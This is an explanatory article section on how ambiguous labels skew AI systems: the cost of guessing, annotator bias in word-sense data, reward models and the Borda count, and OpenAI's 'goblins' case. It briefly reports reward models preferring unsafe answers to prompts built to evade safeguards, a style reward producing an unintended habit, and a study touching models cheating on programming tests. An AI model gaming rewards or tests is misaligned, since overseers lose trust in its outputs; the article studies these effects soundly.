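
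Someone who asks for the weather in Paris almost always means the city in France and would be irritated to be asked whether they meant Paris, Texas.

The arithmetic of guessing can include this irritation. Suppose a question costs the user *c* points' worth of time and always leads to the correct answer. Asking then earns 1 − *c*, and it beats guessing when

*c* < (1 − *p*)(1 + *L*)

With a 3-point penalty for errors and 60% confidence in the invoice date, asking beats guessing if the deduction for asking is below 1.6 points. Abstaining earns 0, though, so asking is the best choice only if the deduction is below 1 point. With the same penalty and 99% confidence about Paris, asking beats guessing only if the deduction is below 0.04 points, and the assistant should just give the forecast. Even with no penalty for errors, asking about the invoice would be worth a deduction of up to 0.4 points,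 but a right-or-wrong test that grades only the first reply gives no credit for asking.

The reply therefore limits the view but does not refute it. A model should ask when the readings are about equally likely or a mistake would have serious consequences, and otherwise use the default reading. It can also state its assumption, as in "4 May, if the sender writes the day first", which the user can read in a few seconds and correct if necessary.

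In practice, it is hard to judge how much harm a mistake would do. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift, and they concede that users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. An open rubric tests whether a model can adjust its answers to a stated penalty, but outside a test the model has to estimate the penalty from the request.

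### When the model has learned only one reading

The incentive to guess matters only if the model is uncertain. Suppose a company trains its date program entirely on British invoices, and the program learns to read "04/05/2026" as 4 May with, say, 99% confidence. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, the program should abstain below 90% confidence, so it answers. By its own estimate, answering will earn 0.99 − 0.01 × 9 = 0.90 points. If the invoice comes from an American firm, the program loses nine points, and it will lose nine more on the next such invoice.

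Harsher penalties wouldn't help much. The program would abstain only if the penalty exceeded 99, and it would then abstain on the British invoices too. Grading could correct the error if the graded examples included American invoices with the right dates, but the program would then be learning the American reading from the grading. If the answer key also followed the British reading, the program would get full marks for every American date it misread.

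Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in the 2025 paper. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, but the model answers about mobile phones, their definition of an error can't count the answer as wrong because it depends only on the prompt and the response. They suggest extending the theory to include hidden context, which the current proof doesn't cover.

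## Whether relabelling removes the error: the case of word senses

If a model learned its default reading from its training labels, the obvious remedy is to correct the labels and retrain it. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) tried this on a large scale in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*. They had language models relabel a standard training corpus, then retrained three older systems on the new labels and changed nothing else.

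The systems perform word sense disambiguation, which means choosing the sense of a word in a sentence from a dictionary's list. For example, in a sentence about a mouse with buttons, "mouse" means the electronic device, which NLP-progress' *Word Sense Disambiguation* gives as the word's fourth sense in the dictionary database WordNet. The training corpus, SemCor, has 226,036 sense labels. According to Sketch Engine's *SemCor*, it consists of 352 texts from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American prose. People chose the labels from an early version of WordNet. A program later converted them to version 3.0, and the conversion may have added errors.

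### How the first sense became the default

WordNet lists a word's senses in order of how often annotators chose them in the Brown Corpus. In *Analysis of a Hand-Tagging Task*, Fellbaum, Grabowski and Landes predicted that new annotators would favour the first sense listed. That sense is usually the broadest, and an annotator who has found a sense that fits has little reason to read the rest of a long list.

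Seventeen students who were training to label SemCor labelled 254 words in a passage of fiction, choosing from an average of 6.6 senses per word. Eight students saw the senses listed in order of frequency, and nine saw them in random order. Fellbaum and Landes, both experienced lexicographers, labelled the same words for comparison.

| Order of the list | Students matched the lexicographers when their choice was listed first | When it was listed lower |
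|---|---|---|
| By frequency | 80.2% | 70.5% |
| Random | 79% | 70% |

Fellbaum and colleagues conclude that only the students with frequency-ordered lists leaned towards the first sense. The second row doesn't fit that conclusion well. In a random list the first sense is no broader than the others, yet the gap is almost as large, so students were probably more likely to choose a sense because it came first, whatever it meant.

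The students also made some of the same errors. When senses were listed in order of frequency, on average 82.5% of the students chose the sense most popular among them, but only 75.2% chose the lexicographers' sense. The most popular sense must therefore have differed from the lexicographers' for some words, and a majority vote would have kept the students' choice.

Systems trained on SemCor also tend to favour a word's first sense. Maru, Conia and colleagues (2022), in *Nibbling at the Hard Core of Word Sense Disambiguation*, examined seven systems on a standard test of 7,253 items. The first sense was correct for 65.2% of the items, but the systems BEM and ESCHER chose it for 72.6% and 71.2%. Without the 1,301 words that have only one sense, the first sense was correct for about 58% of the items, and BEM chose it for about 67%.

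All seven systems got the same 541 items wrong. On these items, they chose the first sense 63% to 80% of the time, though it was correct for only 2% of them. In one sentence, banks were "battling against a strong wind" in the United States, and ESCHER took "wind" to mean moving air. The published scores imply that BEM and ESCHER were each right about 94% of the time when the first sense was correct. When another sense was correct, BEM scored 50.5% and ESCHER 55.2%.

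SemCor's labels can't be the only cause of the bias towards a word's first sense. SyntagRank, which relies on a network of related words instead of labelled sentences, chose the first sense more often than any of the other systems (81.1%). Most words also have one sense that is more common than the rest, so a classifier trained on perfect labels could still overuse it. Relabelling can show how much of the bias came from wrong labels.

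### New labels for old systems

Philippov and colleagues had two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, separately relabel the whole corpus. For each word, each model received the sentence, the five sentences before it, the one after it, and every WordNet sense of the word with its definition, synonyms and examples.

GPT-5.5 disagreed with 21.3% of the old labels (about 48,000), and Gemma with 21.9%. Both disagreed most often on verbs, at about 30%. Some changes were between very similar senses. In a sentence about restricting employee benefits, for example, GPT-5.5 replaced "place restrictions on; curtail" with "place limits on (extent or access)". Other changes seem to be real corrections, such as the one for "improved employee morale", where the label went from "made more desirable or valuable or profitable" to "become or made better in quality". No panel of experts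 checked the new labels, so the 21% disagreement rate can't be treated as an error rate.

The relabelling models might have favoured the top of the list, as the students did. Philippov and colleagues tested this by shuffling the order of the senses in test items. The accuracy of a program that always picked the first sense would have fallen from 61.6% to 25.2%, but GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. GPT-5.5 was evidently choosing senses by their meaning rather than their position.

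The three retrained systems date from 2020 and 2021. BEM converts the word, as used in its sentence, and each definition into lists of numbers, then picks the definition that matches best. ESCHER reads the sentence together with all the definitions and marks the one that fits best. ConSeC extends ESCHER. Philippov and colleagues kept each system's published design and training settings.

They scored the systems on two tests that the relabelling had not touched. Raganato, Camacho-Collados and Navigli (2017) assembled the first, described in *Word Sense Disambiguation*, from five earlier human-labelled sets. Maru and colleagues produced the second by having an expert linguist recheck and correct the first test's labels.

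| System | Original test, old training labels | Original test, GPT-5.5's labels | Corrected test, old training labels | Corrected test, GPT-5.5's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEM | 77.7% | 81.1% | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| ESCHER | 79.6% | 82.4% | 79.3% | 84.8% |
| ConSeC | 81.6% | 84.1% | 82.3% | 87.6% |

All three systems improved, by 2.4 to 3.4 points on the original test and by 5.3 to 6.2 on the corrected one. With Gemma's labels, the gains were 2.0 to 2.5 points on the original test and 4.2 to 5.7 on the corrected one. Most of these scores come from a single training run. However, when Philippov and colleagues trained a newer system three times, its scores varied by at most 0.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains.

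They attribute the larger gains on the corrected test to its cleaner labels, since a system loses marks for a right answer when the test label is wrong. Part of the difference also arises because the corrected test leaves out words with only one sense, which relabelling can't affect. Without those words, the gains on the original test would be about 3.0 to 4.1 points.

### Where the gain came from

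In the old labels, 73.7% of the words had their first sense, compared with 68.1% in GPT-5.5's labels. About half of the changed labels moved away from the first sense, and fewer than a quarter moved to it.

If every new label is right, these figures suggest that the original annotators chose the first sense for about a third of the words that needed a different one, but chose a different sense for only about 7% of the words that needed the first. Random mistakes would not favour the first sense like this.

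The contrast is probably somewhat overstated, because WordNet's ordering of senses depends partly on the labels under test. If a word occurs only once in the labelled texts, the sense annotators gave it becomes its first sense, even if they were wrong. Any relabelling, including a careless one, would then seem to move away from the first sense. This should matter little for common words, because their senses are ordered using many labels.

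The test results avoid this problem because the test sentences come from other texts. Philippov and colleagues split the test items by whether the first sense was correct. The systems trained on GPT-5.5's labels gained 11.7 to 17.6 points on items where another sense was correct and lost 0.5 to 3.3 points on the rest. On a separate set of sentences that all use less frequent senses, BEM gained 23 points.

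The overall gain understates this change because another sense is correct for about 35% of the original test. A gain of 12 points on that part and a loss of 1 point on the rest would raise the total by only about 3.5 points.

The systems had far more room to improve on these items, where they started near 50%, than on the first-sense items, where they started near 94%. That would explain a small gain on first-sense items, but not a loss. The retrained systems chose the first sense less readily, so they lost a few correct answers and gained many more. The old systems had learned the annotators' habit of defaulting to the first sense along with the meanings of the words.

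A developer could try to get the same gain by discouraging the first sense, without changing any labels. *Moving Down the Long Tail of Word Sense Disambiguation with Gloss-Informed Biencoders* (2020), the paper that introduced BEM, reports a test of this in which each sense of a word counted equally in training, however rare it was. This strengthened the training signal for less common senses, but BEM's overall score fell from 79.0 to 77.6. Rebalancing treats correct and mistaken first-sense labels alike, whereas relabelling removes some of the mistaken ones and keeps the information about which senses are common.

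The bias towards particular senses also shrinks when the training examples are balanced from the start. In *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (2020), researchers gave systems the same number of examples of every sense. The bias fell quickly as that number grew, often with only three examples of each sense. It therefore doesn't seem to be a fixed property of the language models underlying these systems.

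### Whether the systems only learned to imitate GPT-5.5

Since a language model wrote the new labels, the retrained systems might only have learned to agree with it. Philippov and colleagues' best answer is that all three systems also matched the original test's labels better. People wrote those labels before either relabelling model existed, so a system that had only learned GPT-5.5's quirks should have matched them less well.

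The share of first senses fell when GPT-5.5 relabelled SemCor, so the model did not simply make the corpus more conventional by giving more words their usual sense. The new labels also cover a slightly wider spread of senses for each word.

A third argument is that labels from GPT-5.5 and Gemma, which come from different companies, differed from SemCor's at nearly the same rate for each part of speech. This is weaker evidence, because models trained on similar text can share mistakes. In the phrase "a 180-page negotiation text", GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 all labelled "negotiation" as a discussion, while three lexicographers all labelled it as the activity of negotiating. A model that makes this mistake would repeat it wherever the phrase occurred in a training corpus it labelled.

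The evaluation could still be circular in one way. The test sets are public, and Philippov and colleagues accept that current models may have been trained on them. GPT-5.5 could have learned the test annotators' habits and reproduced them in its labels for SemCor. Those labels could not include the test answers themselves, because the test sentences are not in SemCor.

GPT-5.5's labels differed from 21.3% of SemCor's but from only 8.2% of the corrected test's. Unless the model had memorised much of that test, most of its differences from SemCor probably reflect faults in SemCor. But this is an indirect estimate, and lexicographers could give a more reliable one by checking a few hundred relabelled words.

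### Senses that experts cannot agree on

Relabelling can correct a label only if the list of senses contains one that is clearly right. Philippov and colleagues asked three professional lexicographers to independently label 363 items from the corrected test. These hard items make up about 7% of the test and were chosen because at least six of eight versions of GPT-5.5 disagreed with the existing label.

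All three lexicographers chose the same sense for only 35.5% of the items. Researchers usually report such agreement as kappa (*κ*), which allows for the agreement that chance would produce:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. On average, two of the lexicographers agreed on an item 54.4% of the time, and chance agreement was at most 1.7% by the standard method, so kappa was 0.537, which is conventionally called moderate agreement.

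Even that figure may be too high. The standard method gives a low estimate of chance agreement because it pools the senses of all the words into one long list, whereas a lexicographer who guessed would be choosing among the few senses of one word. When Philippov and colleagues calculated chance agreement item by item, kappa fell to 0.43.

The lexicographers' comments show several reasons for the disagreements:

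- A report on a court ruling stated that there was "no evidence" that passion had driven the jury. Two lexicographers chose the everyday sense of "evidence" and one the legal sense. Either choice is reasonable.
- A scientist was quoted with the words "says Ray White". WordNet separates speaking aloud from declaring an opinion, but the text doesn't reveal whether he spoke or wrote. The label needs a fact that the article left out.
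- In "even as Chicago and other cities are moving to institute it", the phrase "even as" means "at the same time as". WordNet has no such sense of "even", and all three lexicographers declined to answer.

A more careful annotator could not fix any of these, because the first two require a different set of choices and the third requires adding a missing entry.

Agreement is much higher on ordinary words. Google Research's *A Large Corpus for Supervised Word-Sense Disambiguation* (2017) describes a project that relabelled SemCor with senses from another dictionary. Its annotators reached 0.869 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the dictionaries differ and the Google project didn't select hard items. Still, they suggest that the problem affects a minority of words.

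It is less clear which words those are. In Philippov and colleagues' sample, the lexicographers were unanimous on 52.5% of words with two senses and on 27% of words with eight or more. Passonneau, Salleb-Aoussi and colleagues found in *Word Sense Annotation of Polysemous Words by Multiple Annotators* that agreement varied widely among ten words but did not correlate with the number of senses. Ten words are too few to rule out a general trend, but they show that the number of senses a word has is a poor guide to how well annotators will agree on it.

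### Merging senses

If the list of senses is too fine, merging similar ones should help both people and models. Philippov and colleagues rescored the existing answers from the lexicographers and three leading models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5) using four coarser lists. The models' accuracy is measured on the 307 items on which at least two lexicographers had agreed.

| Sense list | Kappa among lexicographers | Models' average accuracy on hard items |
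|---|---|---|
| WordNet's full list | 0.537 | 66.3% |
| Glite, a list made for language learners | 0.740 | 87.0% |
| CSI, a public list of coarse senses | 0.645 | 78.3% |
| WordNet supersenses, 45 broad categories | 0.683 | 80.7% |
| WordNet Domains, grouped by subject | 0.575 | 81.2% |

Merging senses automatically improves results somewhat, because it can turn a wrong answer into a right one but never the reverse. To measure this effect, Philippov and colleagues merged senses at random 1,000 times, in groups of the same sizes as Glite's. On average, random merging raised kappa by 0.09 and the models' accuracy by 9 to 10 points, while Glite raised kappa by 0.20 and accuracy by 19 to 22 points. About half of Glite's improvement therefore came from merging the particular senses that people and models confuse.

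The best results came from Glite, which belongs to the company that employs most of the researchers. The public lists also produced gains, but smaller ones, and under WordNet Domains the lexicographers' agreement barely rose.

Merging senses removes distinctions that some users may need. A tool for searching court records might have to separate legal evidence from the everyday kind, though a dictionary for learners probably wouldn't. Whether two senses should count as one depends on what the labels are for, which a general corpus like SemCor doesn't specify.

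### How much of the error relabelling removed

On the corrected test, GPT-5.5's labels removed 27% to 30% of each system's errors. The systems' preference for the first sense became weaker but probably did not disappear. If ESCHER was right on about 55% of the items where another sense was correct, it would still be wrong on more than a quarter of those items even with the largest reported gain.

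Some of the remaining error comes from the systems themselves. Philippov and colleagues built a modern version of BEM, called Glite LENS. On the original test, it scored 80.8% when trained on the old labels, about 3 points more than BEM, and 83.6% when trained on the new ones. Better labels and a better system helped by similar amounts. Most of the newer design's advantage came from a newer underlying language model, an updated training method and a wider window of text around the word, which supplies context that relabelling could not.

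The relabelled corpus must also contain GPT-5.5's errors. On the 307 hard test items, it chose the lexicographers' sense only 66.1% of the time. The three leading models also agreed with one another (kappa 0.79) much more than with the lexicographers (0.55), so checking the labels with a second model would miss many of the mistakes. Relabelling may have replaced a strong bias towards the first sense with weaker biases that nobody has yet identified.

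### Beyond word senses

The experiment counts against the idea that mistakes in labels cancel out, since 226,036 labels were not enough to average out the annotators' preference for the first sense. It gives less support to the view that missing context causes systematic error, because SemCor's annotators had the full text in front of them, and a model that read only a few of the same sentences could repair many of their labels.

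That makes word senses well suited to relabelling. Relabelling would not help with the invoice dates, whose labels were already correct, or with the forum comment, whose thread was missing. It works when the context needed to choose a label is still available, the new annotator uses that context better than the old one did, and the list contains a correct answer.

A model can also default to a word's more frequent meaning when its training data has no sense labels to correct. *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* (Navigli, 2026) reviews research that found this in large language models and translation systems. In a test built around ambiguous words, GPT-4 translated about 70% of them suitably, and about 60% in some languages. These systems learned mainly from ordinary text, which uses some meanings of a word more often than others. GPT-4 is now an old model, and GPT-5.5 is far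 better at choosing English senses from a list, but a translator has to notice the rarer meaning without such a list.

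## Whether preference ratings produce the same error

SemCor's annotators had a list of senses to choose from, but the people whose ratings are used to train a chatbot usually just see two answers to the same request and say which is better. The question often leaves out who the answer should be better for, or in what respect, so "better" is an underspecified label.

### How a chat model learns from comparisons

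A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text, but it doesn't reliably behave like an assistant. Developers commonly train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF):

1. Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a single score that predicts those choices.
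3. The developer trains the chat model to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour.

Step 2 usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B:

*P*(A beats B) = e<sup>r(A)</sup> / (e<sup>r(A)</sup> + e<sup>r(B)</sup>)

Here *r* is the score, and the prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores predict an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that A wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. If annotators choose A in 80% of comparisons, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

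The formula makes sense if all annotators share one scale of quality and sometimes make mistakes in applying it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise.

### What "better" leaves out

Annotators often disagree about which of two answers is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets of ratings, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with 10,000 and 12,000 pairs of answers and at least three annotators for each pair. Annotators disagreed on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, even after the researchers set aside cases with only slight preferences.

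They then looked for the causes in samples of these pairs. Length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. For example, one answer to "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" had 356 words and the other had 53. Unclear requests contributed to 20% and 22%. When told to "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model introduced itself as a database and another displayed a command prompt. Mistakes in the answers contributed to only 14% and 24%.

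An annotator who wants a quick answer and one who wants a thorough answer may both choose sensibly, but the dataset records only which answer each preferred. Their reasons are "hidden context", like the sender's address on the invoice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) introduced the term in *Distributional Preference Learning*, and their examples include the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed and the day of the week.

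### Why the scores follow the Borda count

A reward model has to give each answer one score, however many contexts lie behind the ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning then ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison against the available answers:

BC(*a*) = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>b</sub> *p*(*a*, *b*)

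Here *n* is the number of answers, and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of annotators, pooled across contexts, who prefer *a* to *b*. An answer compared with itself counts as half a win.

The proof rests on what happens when training finishes. The procedure moves each answer's score up or down until neither direction reduces the error. At that point, leaving aside a small penalty on large scores that doesn't affect the ranking,

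Σ<sub>b</sub> *σ*(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)) = Σ<sub>b</sub> *p*(*a*, *b*)

Here *σ* is the Bradley-Terry formula, written in terms of the gap. The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for *a*, and the right side is its actual number of wins. If *a* had a higher Borda count than *b* but no higher a score, its predicted wins against each opponent would be no higher than *b*'s. Its predicted total would then be no higher either, which contradicts the equation. The scores must therefore put the answers in Borda order.

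The mathematics is undisputed. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who assumed the formula described people's preferences correctly. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) derives the theorem again without the penalty on large scores.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested this in a simulation. The options were numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's benefit equalled its number, while above 0.8, a hidden coin flip either doubled the benefit or cut it to zero, so the average still equalled the number. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count, not the average. By the Borda count, an option at 0.9 ranks the same as one at 0.4, because it loses half the time against any other option.

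The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) shows that under these assumptions, if every context favours the same answer of a pair, the reward model at least scores that answer higher. Real reward models compute all their scores from shared parameters, which can break this guarantee. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward model limited to a weighted sum of fixed features can rank an answer below one that every annotator considered worse.

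### The student-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps American students apply to college. The company asks customers whether they like being told about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students. Most customers, perhaps 80%, come from high-income families and would rather read about something else.

Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Answer A covers another topic and answer B explains the grant.

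| | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Answer B | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Whichever suits the student | 1 | 10 | 2.8 |

B does more good on average, but A wins 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores A 1.39 higher. The scores would be the same if the grant were worth 100 to each low-income student instead of 10.

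Reinforcement learning then enlarges the lead. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues analyse, the finished chat model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to

(starting probability) × e<sup>βr</sup>

where *β* sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. If A and B start out equally likely, A's share is 80% when *β* is 1, 94% when it is 2 and 98.5% when it is 3. Unlike the invoice program, which lost the rarer reading only at decoding, this model loses most of the minority's answer in training, so sampling will seldom bring it back.

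Many developers also take a majority vote on each pair before training the reward model. With five raters drawn from these customers, A would win the vote 94% of the time, and its lead would double to about 2.79.

A developer could instead ask customers to rate each answer and train the model to predict the ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary least-squares regression would then learn the averages, 0.8 and 2.0, and prefer B. But this works only if people's ratings measure benefit on a common scale. A few people with extreme preferences can also sway a model that follows averages, which Siththaranjan and colleagues consider potentially dangerous. Comparisons can be distorted too, because under the Borda count people can sometimes gain by misreporting what they prefer.

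More comparisons of the same kind would not reveal the averages. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone, while B is worth 3 to half the customers and −1 to the other half. B is better by 1 on average. If B were instead worth 1 to half the customers and −3 to the rest, it would be worse by 1 on average. Half the customers prefer B in both cases, so no method that uses only these comparisons can distinguish the two cases. Halpern and colleagues survey some ways to learn more, such as collecting two comparisons from each annotator, asking for the best of three answers or recording how long people take to decide. All of these rely on further assumptions about how people choose.

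Supplying the missing context would help more in this example than any of these. A chatbot that knew the student's family income, or asked about it, could give each student the right answer and reach the average of 2.8.

### When a third answer changes the winner

With only two answers, the Borda count is the same as majority rule. With three, the two can disagree, as Siththaranjan and colleagues show with an example like this:

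| Answer | Benefit | Average benefit | Wins against the other two | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6.0 | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 40% against A, 90% against C | 65% |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 40% against A, 10% against B | 25% |

A has the highest average benefit, and a majority prefers it to each of the others, but the reward model gives B the highest score because raters prefer B to C by such a wide margin. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure that preference training inherits from the Borda count. Critics complain that the rule favours bland answers, which few people object to, over distinctive ones.

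If nobody had drafted C, A would have won. So what the reward model learns about A and B depends on which other drafts were in the pool. Halpern and colleagues expect this to matter for language models, which tend to word the same answer in many slightly different ways. If the pool contained ten paraphrases of C, B would get ten easy wins.

Taking a majority vote on each pair first would also have made A the winner, because A wins both of its contests. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, a different voting rule that counts the contests an answer wins. The vote can change which answer the model learns to give, though developers may think of it as a way to clean up noise.

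According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, preference learning does rank answers by average benefit when the hidden context adds the same kind of independent, well-behaved noise to every answer. The view that ambiguity averages out roughly assumes this condition, which fails in the student-aid example because income affects the value of the two answers in opposite ways.

### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness

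Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset from Anthropic to test the effect of hidden context. For half of the pairs, annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and for the other half, the more harmless one. A reward model trained on all the pairs doesn't learn which criterion each annotator was using.

With the original data, the models could tell from the prompt which question the annotators had been asked, much as "25/12/2026" reveals a date format, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to draw out harmful answers. To hide the context, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. (When it used the same standard as the annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time.) The results therefore show what happens when the context is hidden, and it was less hidden in the dataset Anthropic released.

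They then gave each reward model pairs of answers, one safe and one unsafe, to prompts written to get round a chatbot's safeguards.

| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the unsafe answer | Matched annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by average | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
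| Mean and spread, ranked cautiously | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten score levels, ranked by average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten score levels, ranked cautiously | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model trained on both kinds of label preferred a quarter of the unsafe answers. This is probably because an answer that complies with a harmful request looks helpful, and the model had no information about which judgements took harm into account.

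The last four rows use the researchers' alternative, distributional preference learning. The reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores, either as a mean and a spread or as probabilities for ten score levels. An answer that is good by one standard and bad by the other should get a wide range. The cautious ranking uses a score near the bottom of each answer's range, so it places these answers lower.

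The method did detect the mixture. The researchers measured the share of variation in scores that the answers themselves explained, and attributed the rest to hidden context. In the version with a mean and a spread, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, and 0.53 for the two together. In the other version, the corresponding shares were 0.63, 0.53, and 0.41. The harmlessness and combined shares in that version are fairly close, and a developer with only the mixed data would have nothing to compare 0.41 with.

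Cautious ranking cut the preference for unsafe answers from 25.1% to 13.4% in the better version, while helpfulness fell by two points. Without it, both distributional models did worse than the standard one. The improvement therefore depends on choosing to be cautious, which suits safety better than some other conflicts. In the student-aid example, each answer is worth nothing to somebody, so ranking answers by their worst case gives no reason to choose B.

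### Tests on ordinary ratings

The data from Zhang and colleagues provided a harder test because the disagreements in it arose naturally. A reward model that had learned how often people disagree should give nearly equal scores to two answers that people are split on. The researchers tested how well several models could identify pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, using a measure where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

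| Reward model | Chose the preferred answer (MultiPref / HelpSteer2) | Picked out divisive pairs (MultiPref / HelpSteer2) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, trained on every annotator's label | 64.8% / 67.8% | 0.44 / 0.49 |
| Mean and spread, as proposed in 2023 | 53.3% / 57.4% | 0.55 / 0.57 |
| Mean and spread, as revised by Zhang and colleagues | 66.4% / 68.4% | 0.62 / 0.58 |

The standard model was no better than guessing at finding divisive pairs, although it had trained on every vote. Soft labels had a similar weakness in the study of Arabic comments. The 2023 method did slightly better than guessing but became much worse at choosing the preferred answer. The revised version, which also learns from ties and from how strongly annotators felt, recovered that loss. It still detects disagreement only weakly, so the clear signal in the 2023 experiment was probably due in large part to the sharp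 conflict between the two sets of instructions.

*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) raises a different objection, that a range of scores for each answer doesn't record which scores come from the same people. Suppose a robot's route has two stages, and each stage pleases only one of two groups. The ranges look the same whether one group likes both stages or each group likes one, though only the second route is fair. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues propose learning a set of complete reward functions, which keeps each group's preferences together. They accept that the problem matters less for a chatbot's single reply than for a sequence of actions.

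### OpenAI's goblins

Rewards for style can also go wrong. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. These mentions became more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

Mentions of "goblin" were concentrated in responses to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. These responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions, so they averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The personality's instructions asked for an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and for playful language, but the portion that OpenAI published doesn't mention any creatures.

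OpenAI then compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

The company applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet as mentions of the creatures became more common with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favoured a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contained goblins, and the model began to mention goblins more often. Some of its outputs then became training examples for later models. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

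OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, although it never launched with the Nerdy setting. OpenAI instructed Codex, its coding tool, not to mention the creatures unless they were clearly relevant. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt.

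### Whether "playful" was an underspecified label

OpenAI presents the case as generalisation, where a model applies what it was rewarded for in one situation to unrelated ones. It doesn't mention ambiguous or underspecified labels, so attributing the case to them is an interpretation.

The interpretation fits the start of the story fairly well. "Playful" doesn't specify what kind of playfulness is wanted or how often. A scorer who sees one answer at a time may reasonably find a goblin charming, and can't see that the same goblin has turned up in thousands of other answers. OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. On this reading, the reward consistently favored the same interpretation of "playful", and training led the model to produce it routinely.

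But OpenAI doesn't say whether people or an automatic grader gave the scores, or what instructions the scorer had. An automatic grader might have favored fantasy words, in which case a fuller definition of "playful" might have changed nothing. There is also no sign of hidden context like the students' income. The model was given the Nerdy instructions whenever the reward applied, and the habit still spread to conversations without them.

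Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of spread in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained small models on example answers rather than with rewards. The answers always mentioned goblins, and the system prompts included the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy instructions. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned goblins, averaged over three such prompts.

| Training | With the persona prompt used in training | With other prompts |
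|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| No system prompt, then persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training only under a persona prompt kept the goblins almost entirely within that persona. After earlier goblin training without a system prompt, the same persona training raised the rate outside the persona from 46.4% to 68.0%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default persona that influences all the others, and that a habit spreads when training changes this default.

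This resembles OpenAI's account, in which outputs from one round of training entered the next, but only loosely, because the first stage had already taught the model to mention goblins everywhere. In a cleaner test, the researchers first used ordinary web text, without goblin training, to train a model to answer under the Nerdy line as it would with no system prompt. The gap between the goblin rate under that line and the rate elsewhere then shrank only from 61.9 to 51.3 points. The same step almost eliminated the gap for another habit, cheating on programming tests.

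The experiments show that a habit can spread without a vague label, since every training answer contained a goblin and that needed no interpretation. Underspecification therefore explains, at most, why the reward favoured goblins in the first place. OpenAI could test this by rescoring the same outputs with a more detailed description of the style it wanted. If the preference for creature words disappeared, the vague description would be a likely cause. OpenAI's account doesn't report such a test.

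## How far an error travels when one system answers many people

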